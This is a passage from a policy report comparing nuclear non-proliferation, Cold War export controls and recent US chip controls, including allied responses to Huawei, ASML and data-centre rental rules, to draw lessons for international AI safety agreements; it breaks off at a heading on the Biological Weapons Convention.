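Lanoszka doubts that this changed anything. West German leaders had already decided against an independent bomb. Barzel apparently left the threat out of his written summary for the chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, who never signed the treaty. Willy Brandt's government signed it in 1969, after an election brought a new coalition to power. The United States and the Soviet Union had both made concessions over the treaty by then, but Lanoszka attributes the signature mainly to the change of government. The evidence that American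 officials made threats, as Gerzhoy claims, is therefore stronger than the evidence that the threats were decisive.

A quarrel over money shows why such threats were hard to believe. Keeping six divisions in West Germany drained dollars from the United States, which wanted the West Germans to compensate by buying American weapons. In October 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the West German defence minister privately that the troops would stay only if the payments continued. The next day he promised publicly that they would stay as long as they were needed. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised.

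Washington could not easily carry out its threat to withdraw, because doing so would have weakened its own position against the Soviet Union. West Germany's growing economy also made it less vulnerable to sanctions.

Miller largely accepts Gerzhoy's account but asks how much reassurance an ally needs. Troops and consultation were apparently not enough for West Germany, which became interested in nuclear weapons again after President Lyndon Johnson abandoned a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear force. Miller also asks why an ally would start a weapons programme if it knew its protector would make it stop. He suggests that the United States had not yet shown it would enforce its policy, so West Germany may not have expected such pressure.

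### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had reason to believe that sending troops to Vietnam had secured it lasting protection. President Park Chung-hee asked Richard Nixon about American troop withdrawals in August 1969 and received no direct answer. The following March, Nixon's government decided to remove one of the two American divisions in South Korea, reducing the force from about 61,000 to 40,000. In August 1970, Vice President Spiro Agnew said that all American troops would leave within five years.

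Seoul set up two new defence agencies that month and began a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1972. By 1974 it had contracted a French company to design a *reprocessing* plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Lanoszka argues that the troop withdrawals caused this. The timing fits, and Park protested repeatedly about the cuts, but Lanoszka acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of the link. North Korean commandos had also tried to kill Park in 1968, which might have been reason enough to want a bomb.

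The United States discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme and pressed the country between 1974 and 1976 to cancel it and ratify the NPT. Threatening to remove more US troops could have made the problem worse, so Lanoszka thinks economic and technological pressure is more effective. South Korea was exposed to such pressure because it relied on the United States for much of its civilian nuclear technology and fuel. The weapons programme was also primitive, so South Korea had less to lose by giving it up.

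In 1977 President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. Some observers think the plan encouraged further secret nuclear work, and South Korea continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s. Carter eventually dropped the plan, and South Korea never built a bomb.

Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons from about 1967 to 1977, as the United States reduced its military commitment and improved relations with Beijing. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* includes Taiwan among four case studies of how Washington can make a country reverse a weapons programme. Lanoszka puts more emphasis on how Taiwan evaded American pressure, because it resumed the work in 1987. The two accounts partly agree, since Taiwan never obtained a weapon but stopping it took more than one attempt.

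Taiwan's last attempt to develop nuclear weapons helps show what an alliance adds, because its defence treaty with the United States had ended in 1980. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have supplied plutonium. They could do this without a treaty because they had a well-placed informant and Taiwan still needed American arms and reactor fuel.

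### What the statistics show

Three cases cannot show how guarantees affect countries in general. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concludes that guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Researchers in this field usually record whether each country was exploring, pursuing or possessing nuclear weapons in each year, or doing none of these. They then compare countries with and without a guarantee, allowing for other differences such as the threats each country faces.

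Lanoszka criticises the data, noting that researchers disagree about where exploring nuclear weapons ends and pursuing them begins. One common dataset includes Indonesia because of its leaders' statements but omits West Germany, Japan and Italy, although all three tried to acquire technology that could produce material for a bomb. Omitting West Germany removes one of the clearest cases of an ally that remained interested despite a strong guarantee. Lanoszka also reports that other statistical studies have had mixed results, including a finding that having a nuclear protector makes little difference to whether a state has a weapons programme.

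According to Lanoszka, over half of the thirty or so states that at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons were on the American side. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. These figures may make American guarantees look less effective than they were, because Soviet allies had much less freedom to choose and the United States often protected the countries that felt most threatened.

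Cause and effect can also run in the other direction. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a state's pursuit of nuclear weapons can strengthen a great power's commitment to it. If Washington offers its firmest guarantees to the allies most tempted to build nuclear weapons, guarantees will appear less effective at preventing proliferation than they are.

The effect of threats may be hard to see for a similar reason. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt existing nuclear programmes but have deterred states from starting new ones. Suppose 20 states are tempted by nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on American trade and drop the idea for fear of sanctions, while five that depend on it very little go ahead. If the United States then imposes sanctions on those five and none of them stops, sanctions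 will have failed every time Washington used them, even though the threat of them deterred three quarters of the tempted states.

This argument draws on a pattern in which nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but few did so afterwards. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* counted only a couple between 1980 and its publication. Other things also changed in those years, including NPT membership, which grew. Lanoszka adds that Washington kept its pressure on South Korea and Taiwan quiet, so it is unclear how other governments would have learned from it. Even so, Miller and Lanoszka both conclude that it is easier to stop a state from starting a programme than to end one. If the same is true of AI, a leading state should attach conditions to chips and models before its allies have built industries that depend on weak rules.

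### The cost of making threats

Threats can damage the trust that makes an alliance useful. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials, former officials and experts from sixteen European NATO countries answered an anonymous survey about their own country acquiring nuclear weapons. Average support was about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined the United States abandoning their country regardless of what the country did, and to 2.18 when they imagined it threatening to do so unless the country spent more on defence. The results suggest that a conditional threat does less harm than abandonment, but the sample was small, the scenarios were hypothetical, and most respondents still opposed nuclear weapons.

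States with unreliable partners also form more alliances to spread the risk, according to *International reputation and alliance portfolios*. Each new partner reduces what an ally would lose if it fell out with Washington, so *B* shrinks. If a leader repeatedly uses threats to win concessions, each threat may therefore work less well than the last.

### How much the alliance itself explains

Sceptics think that a state's own interests and its dependence on the leading state explain most of its behaviour, and that a formal alliance adds little. Sweden and Switzerland are evidence for this view. Both were neutral and worked on nuclear weapons for over twenty years after 1945, then gave up around 1970 without an American defence treaty. Sweden may have counted on American help in a war, but it had no formal promise. Britain and France had American guarantees and still built nuclear weapons.

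Domestic politics also explains why several American allies held back. Lanoszka attributes Norway's restraint largely to its own politics, and says Australia cancelled its weapons effort when the Labor Party came to power. Japan ratified the NPT because of domestic politics and an inspection agreement it found acceptable. In each case *C* fell for domestic reasons, so Washington had less persuading to do.

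But this argument is strongest when a state gives up a programme. It is weaker for the many states that never started one, because a guarantee may have shaped their interests long before anyone had to threaten them. Nearly half of the respondents to the European survey called the American alliance the most important reason their government was not pursuing nuclear weapons. They may have overstated this to discourage the United States from leaving, though they had little to gain by doing so in an anonymous survey.

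People who think American leadership matters also disagree about the role of coercion. In H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), Miller agrees with the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons that the United States is still at the centre of the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but he thinks she understates how much Washington has relied on coercion.

Threatening to withdraw the security guarantee would probably be a mistake in a dispute over AI safety. The United States was reluctant to leave West Germany even over payments for the troops stationed there, so few allies would believe that it would leave over a rule on testing models. Access to chips and frontier models is more credible leverage, because Washington can restrict it without leaving an ally undefended. But if Washington opposes a safety rule, an ally that relies on American technology may decide that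 adopting the rule is too risky, even if the rule would make its people safer.

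## Technology controls among US allies, from CoCom to advanced chips

The United States has tried to keep advanced technology from its rivals since the late 1940s, and it has usually needed its allies to do the same. If an American company gives up a sale to Moscow or Beijing and a German or Japanese company takes it, the rival still gets the technology and only the American company loses. Washington has therefore spent decades asking friendly governments to block such sales by their own companies.

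### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with the United States and six West European countries. Canada, West Germany, Japan and others joined within four years. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks, so it relied on better technology, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). To keep that lead, members had to control exports of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

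CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement and had no power to enforce its decisions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes its three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. It banned some items, set quotas for others, and let members sell the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them.

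Suppose a Dutch company wanted to sell Poland a computer on the banned list. The Dutch government would request an exception at CoCom's weekly meeting, and every member had to agree. If the United States objected, the Dutch were supposed to refuse the licence, though no law stopped them from granting it. Adding an item to the list also required unanimity, so any other member could block an American proposal.

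At first the United States had a lot of leverage. In 1949 it gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. The number of banned items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, then fell to 118 by July 1958. The decline in aid may have caused some of that fall, but the Korean War had also ended, so the allies had less to fear.

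The US Battle Act threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. The United States never carried out the threat. Instead, it approved exceptions in CoCom, which gave it grounds to keep aiding allies that made such sales. By the 1970s, about half of all requests for exceptions came from the United States, partly because it led the world in computers. The 1979 chapter concluded that American economic leverage over the other members had disappeared, yet Europe and Japan still found CoCom useful. This fits Keohane's argument that states keep useful institutions even after the leading state loses its dominance.

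A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that the United States was losing over 188,000 jobs and $9 billion in output a year because of its export controls, without much benefit to its security (Multinational Monitor, 1987).

### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the United States tried to make its allies comply with a ban they had not agreed to. Several West European countries were lending the Soviet Union money and selling it equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia, and planned to buy the gas. Washington worried that they would depend on Soviet energy and that the gas sales would earn Moscow hard currency. The Europeans wanted the gas, and their manufacturers needed the orders during a recession.

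After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence, even for contracts they had already signed. John Brown, a British engineering company, was due to deliver turbines that contained General Electric technology.

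Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver the equipment, and West German and Italian companies shipped theirs too. Washington punished several of them by cutting off American oil and gas technology. It lifted the ban in November, less than five months after extending it, in return for little more than joint studies of trade with the Soviet bloc. Siberian gas reached Western Europe in 1984.

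The allies disagreed with the aim and faced a large cost, so *C* in the compliance inequality was high. Washington's penalties on a few companies barely changed what a government would lose by refusing. The allies also doubted that the United States was making a comparable sacrifice, because Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. American farmers could therefore sell to Moscow while European turbine makers could not.

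### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Allied governments were much more cooperative when a company broke a rule they had already accepted. In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut smoother submarine propellers, which are quieter and harder to detect. CoCom members had agreed not to sell it such machines. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker that supplied the computer controls, according to the Christian Science Monitor. The exporters gave officials false descriptions of the equipment. The Soviet Union received eight machines, and CoCom learned of the sale only in 1985, when an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to the committee.

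The scandal became public in 1987. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the contract's value, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports that the Japanese government barred the company from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year, tightened its export law and doubled the number of investigators. Norway also strengthened its law, according to American talking points from 1987 that the CIA (1987) later released.

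The US Senate wanted a harsher penalty and voted 92 to 5 for an amendment to ban imports from Toshiba. The Senate's version would have covered most products from the whole Toshiba group for two to five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) describes how American companies that feared losing millions of dollars lobbied against the ban. Reagan's administration threatened a veto, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported, and Congress settled for a much narrower law in 1988. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and stopped US agencies from buying from their parent companies. The threat of a ban helped bring about Japanese reforms, but Washington could not impose the full ban without hurting American companies.

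Illegal sales to the Soviet Union were also more common than the punishments suggested. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, along with Kongsberg controls. CoCom depended on national officials to detect such sales, and they missed or ignored many.

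### The end of CoCom

CoCom's members closed it in March 1994. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the National Academies had found in 1991 that support for controls on dual-use goods was weakening. In 1996 a larger group set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell one another about some of the sales they make or refuse. Each government decides which export licences to grant, and none can veto another's sale.

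Wassenaar members can add items to the control lists only by consensus, so Russia can block additions. The members also have no agreed target countries, and many have close trade ties with China. When the United States decided to restrict China's access to telecoms and chip technology, it had to approach governments separately or act alone.

### The campaign against Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei is one of the world's largest makers of telecoms equipment. From 2018 the United States urged other countries to keep it out of their 5G mobile networks, because Beijing might use the equipment to spy on them or disrupt the networks. Huawei denies that it would allow this. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that countries that used Huawei could lose intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States. Washington had less to offer them because, as the Council on Foreign Relations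 pointed out, no American company sold a complete 5G system. Governments that excluded Huawei generally had to buy from its European or South Korean competitors.

Even close US allies treated Huawei differently. Australia banned the company in August 2018, but Canada did not do so until May 2022. South Korea left the choice to its phone companies. Germany agreed in 2024 to remove Huawei from the core of its network by the end of 2026. In Malaysia, which is not a US ally, then prime minister Mahathir Mohamad played down the risk of spying, asking "what is there to spy on in Malaysia?", according to The Strategist's *Cybersecurity and geopolitics*.

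Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, tested whether ties to the United States affected how countries treated Huawei. They used news reports to rate 70 countries with large economies on a four-point scale as of October 2021. Six had banned Huawei completely, 23 had restricted it heavily or had phone companies that were choosing its competitors, 23 were fairly open to it, and 18 used it freely. US allies appeared in all four groups. Japan and Britain had bans, France had restrictions, Turkey was fairly open to Huawei, and Hungary, Thailand and the Philippines used it freely.

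Christie and colleagues then estimated how likely a country was to fall into the two extreme groups, given its security ties.

| Country's ties to the United States | Likelihood of using Huawei freely | Likelihood of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Not an ally or strategic partner | 41% | 2% |
| Ally or strategic partner | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest US troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most US troops | 5% | 25% |
| Buys no arms from the United States | 31% | 4% |
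| Buys the largest share of its arms from the United States | 8% | 18% |

The number of US troops in a country was the best predictor of its choice on Huawei. The evidence that formal alliances and partnerships mattered was weaker, and trade with the United States had no measurable effect. This suggests that dependence on American protection matters more than having a treaty. But in the model, even a country with the most US troops had only a one-in-four chance of banning Huawei completely.

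The study cannot show that protection caused these choices. It tested security ties in a separate model from wealth, military spending and trade, and countries that host many US troops may also be richer or have more reason to fear China. Sweden banned Huawei before joining NATO, and it is home to Ericsson, one of Huawei's main competitors.

### The foreign direct product rule

While diplomats were trying to persuade governments, the US Commerce Department restricted Huawei's supply of chips. It had limited American exports to the company in May 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. A year later the department stopped this with a *foreign direct product rule*, which applies American export law to some goods that foreign companies make abroad.

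To see how such a rule works, take a Taiwanese factory that has made a chip for Huawei.

1. The factory checks whether ordinary American export law covers the chip. It does if the chip comes from the United States or if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. This chip has no American parts, so the ordinary law does not cover it.
2. The factory checks how it made the chip. The rule can apply if the factory used certain American software or technology, or if important equipment in the factory was itself a product of that technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools.
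3. It looks at where the chip is going. Each version of the rule names countries, companies or uses, and the 2020 version named Huawei.
4. If the chip meets both conditions, the factory needs an American licence to ship it, even though the chip will never enter the United States.
5. If the factory ships the chip without a licence, Washington can fine it and stop it from receiving American goods and technology.

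TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 to comply with US export controls. Reagan had claimed similar authority over foreign companies in 1982 but had to retreat. The Europeans could finish the pipeline despite the American ban, whereas TSMC could not replace its American tools and would have struggled to run its factories without them. Farrell and Newman's argument about hubs explains this difference well. Taiwan's government also did not order TSMC to defy the United States.

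The new rule also helped change British policy. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided, despite American warnings, to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G network. In July it reversed the decision, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and telling phone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

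The official reason was that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the American rule and concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, whose security British engineers could no longer vouch for. But the politics had changed too. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had voted against the government over Huawei, and relations with Beijing had worsened because of the pandemic and a new security law in Hong Kong. The chip rule may have been decisive, or ministers may have used it as a respectable reason to do what their own party wanted. Either way, American threats about intelligence sharing had not been enough in January.

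### Machines for making chips

Washington then turned to the machines China needed to make its own advanced chips. It had already persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, recounts that one of these machines contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine.

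On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Washington acted before its allies had agreed to do the same, so for months American equipment makers lost sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make.

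The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July, just over nine months after the American ones. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) machines. DUV is an older technology, but it can still make fairly advanced chips with extra steps. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

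Chinese companies bought a lot of chipmaking equipment while they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). By one estimate, their stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. Many of those purchases were legal because the controls left out older models.

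The controls have still made chips more expensive for China. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the advanced chips Chinese factories make with DUV machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so the factories need twice as many silicon wafers for the same output. But China is also replacing foreign suppliers. Chinese companies' share of the country's spending on chipmaking tools has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

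The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and claimed authority over two more DUV models. A year later, the Dutch government updated its controls and took over licensing for both. In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The extension exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. Allies with similar controls could therefore keep making their own licensing decisions, which gave other allies a reason to adopt such controls.

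The United States later loosened some controls on China. In November 2025, after trade talks, it began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). The Trump administration also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case.

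Meanwhile, Congress was seeking more from the allies through the MATCH Act, which would restrict most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then impose the controls on foreign companies if those governments had not adopted matching ones. The Senate's version sets a deadline of 150 days, which could be extended once by up to 90 days, while the House's version allows 240 days. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk and that the Dutch objected to Nvidia's exemption.

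The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November 2026. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners and said it preferred to decide licences case by case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European Union objected too. In early December congressional leaders nevertheless agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Earlier versions would have banned ASML from servicing its restricted machines in China, but the leaders made one concession by allowing the company to apply for American permission to do so (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

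### Chips in other countries' data centres

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent one abroad. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

The Biden administration responded that month with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide but exempted 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan. Poland and most of NATO's other eastern members were not exempt, so the rule treated some countries the United States had promised to defend better than others. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

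Its replacement came on 15 November 2026 and took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already in place. For example, the owner of a data centre in Malaysia will need American permission to begin renting its American chips to such a company next year.

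The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100 this gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A customer could legally rent slightly fewer chips than this and, on the assumptions used earlier for hidden clusters, reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence in about 16 days. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that share work, but a customer might still divide its rentals among unconnected sites.

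The United States also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand (a treaty ally) and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of smuggling. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. This exemption gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. The Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

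In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that the rule is legally sound. It notes that BIS used to describe renting out computing power as a service outside its control, and had asked Congress for a law to change this. A data centre owner who loses a licence may therefore challenge the rule in court.

### Withholding technology and restraining one's own companies

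The United States got the most from its allies when it controlled something they could not replace, or when they already shared its view of the danger. It got the least in the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, when neither was true. Even successful pressure took time, which China used to stock up. Allies also looked at what the United States itself was giving up, so American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1982 and Nvidia's sales to China in 2026 made its demands harder to defend.

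AI safety rules would burden different companies than export controls do. Under export controls, a Dutch company such as ASML loses customers but keeps its technology and can go on improving it. A rule that made developers test their models or delay dangerous ones would fall mainly on American companies. Most allies would give up little and might gain protection. Persuading the US government to restrain its own companies would be harder, and control over ASML's exports does not help with that.

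Allies can withhold technology without the rival's consent. CoCom did not need the Soviet Union to agree, and the chip controls are working as intended if China falls behind. An agreement to develop AI cautiously, however, fails if China stays out and races. Export controls may even make such an agreement harder to reach, because Beijing could reasonably suspect that an American safety proposal was another attempt to hold it back.

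Compliance is also easier to check for machines than for a developer's tests and research. ASML's machines are huge and need regular servicing, so the company has a good idea of where they are.

One control in the Diffusion Rule came closer to restraining American developers. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. The control was meant to keep rivals from obtaining the models, and companies could still have built any model at home. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the United States never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

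Supporters of a US-led coalition can still argue that export controls give governments tools they could use for safety. Data centres that have to identify their large Chinese customers could also identify any customer who trains a very large model. The United States could make chip licences conditional on safety testing and prompt reporting of accidents, much as it now requires licensees to keep chips away from China. Allies would have good reason to ask that American companies meet the same conditions, but the exemptions in the November 2026 rule suggest Washington would be reluctant to agree.

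## Nuclear, biological and ozone treaties: how rivals and bystanders were brought in

Unlike export controls, an agreement to develop AI cautiously would need China's consent. Governments have sought agreements with their rivals on other dangerous technologies since 1945, with very uneven results. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed within months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

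### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how to prevent an arms race. The committee's advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.

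*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the authority in this plan would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no state would start the next race far ahead. An international AI laboratory could divide its data centres between rivals for the same reason, although a state that had copied the best model's weights would still have a head start.

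The authority would also do its own research. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the advisers thought an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

Two of their technical assumptions were wrong. They believed uranium was rare enough to control at the mine, but by the 1950s it was clearly more abundant than that. They also believed they could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which is not possible. An AI agreement that relied on scarce chips, or on safeguards built into a model, would depend on similar assumptions, which could also be wrong.

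President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. The advisers had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted Moscow. Baruch's one major change was to add penalties, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history. Under his version, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

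Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then halted the process. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

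On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Britain, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands were among the ten, but their support made no difference because the plan was useless without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council.

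Better American diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan. The historian David Holloway examined Stalin's papers for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* and found that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko's recollection is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the timing of the programme, which carried out its first test in August 1949.

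Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. Critics such as Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided.

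Inspection was a harder problem because inspectors with enough freedom to rule out a secret bomb project would also have learned where the Soviet Union kept its factories and bases, which American war planners wanted to know. The order of steps also mattered because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be worse off if the other then walked away. An American proposal that required China to declare all its chips before the United States accepted any limits would expose China to the same risk.

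### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain in 1953, which he called Atoms for Peace. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency inspects nuclear sites but, unlike the proposed Atomic Development Authority, does not own the world's mines and plants. The Soviet Union dismissed Eisenhower's offer as propaganda but joined the agency anyway.

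By the mid-1960s the superpowers shared an interest in stopping other countries from building nuclear weapons. Each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and every new nuclear state was another place where a war could start. The Soviet Union was especially afraid of a West German bomb. Once Washington had dropped its plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear force, the two governments could submit identical draft treaties in August 1967.

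The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them. All other members had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of their civilian nuclear work. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

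Some American allies demanded more. West Germany, Italy and Japan worried that inspectors would steal their companies' secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made the same offer for its own. The treaty did not require these offers, but the United States would have found it difficult to ask allies to accept a burden it refused.

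The IAEA's checks, called *safeguards*, work like a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then measure the material, take samples and compare the results with the state's accounts. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, their uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to detect any removal.

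An audit of declared material cannot find a site that a state has not declared. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, yet ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which each state may accept or decline. It lets inspectors visit more places and test dust and soil for traces of nuclear work.

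India, which never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in May 1974. It had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. The test embarrassed the exporting countries, and seven of them began meeting in London the following year to agree on common conditions for sales. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union took part, and so did France, although it had not joined the NPT.

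The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. West Germany went ahead with a large nuclear deal with Brazil despite American objections, but France later cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. In 2008 the United States, which wanted closer relations with India, persuaded the group to exempt India from its main condition, that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The exemption made the rules look negotiable for countries Washington favoured.

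Chip export controls differ from this arrangement because China is their main target. In 1975 the Soviet Union was a rival of the United States, but it was also a supplier that wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. A comparable AI group would need China to help decide which buyers should not receive advanced chips or models.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. The treaty only partly explains why the number stayed low, because many countries never wanted a bomb, and American guarantees and pressure held back several allies. The five recognised nuclear states still have their arsenals, so governments without weapons have good reason to say that those five have not kept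 their part of the bargain. Proponents of a non-proliferation treaty for AI would have to explain why two countries could keep building frontier models while everyone else renounced them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

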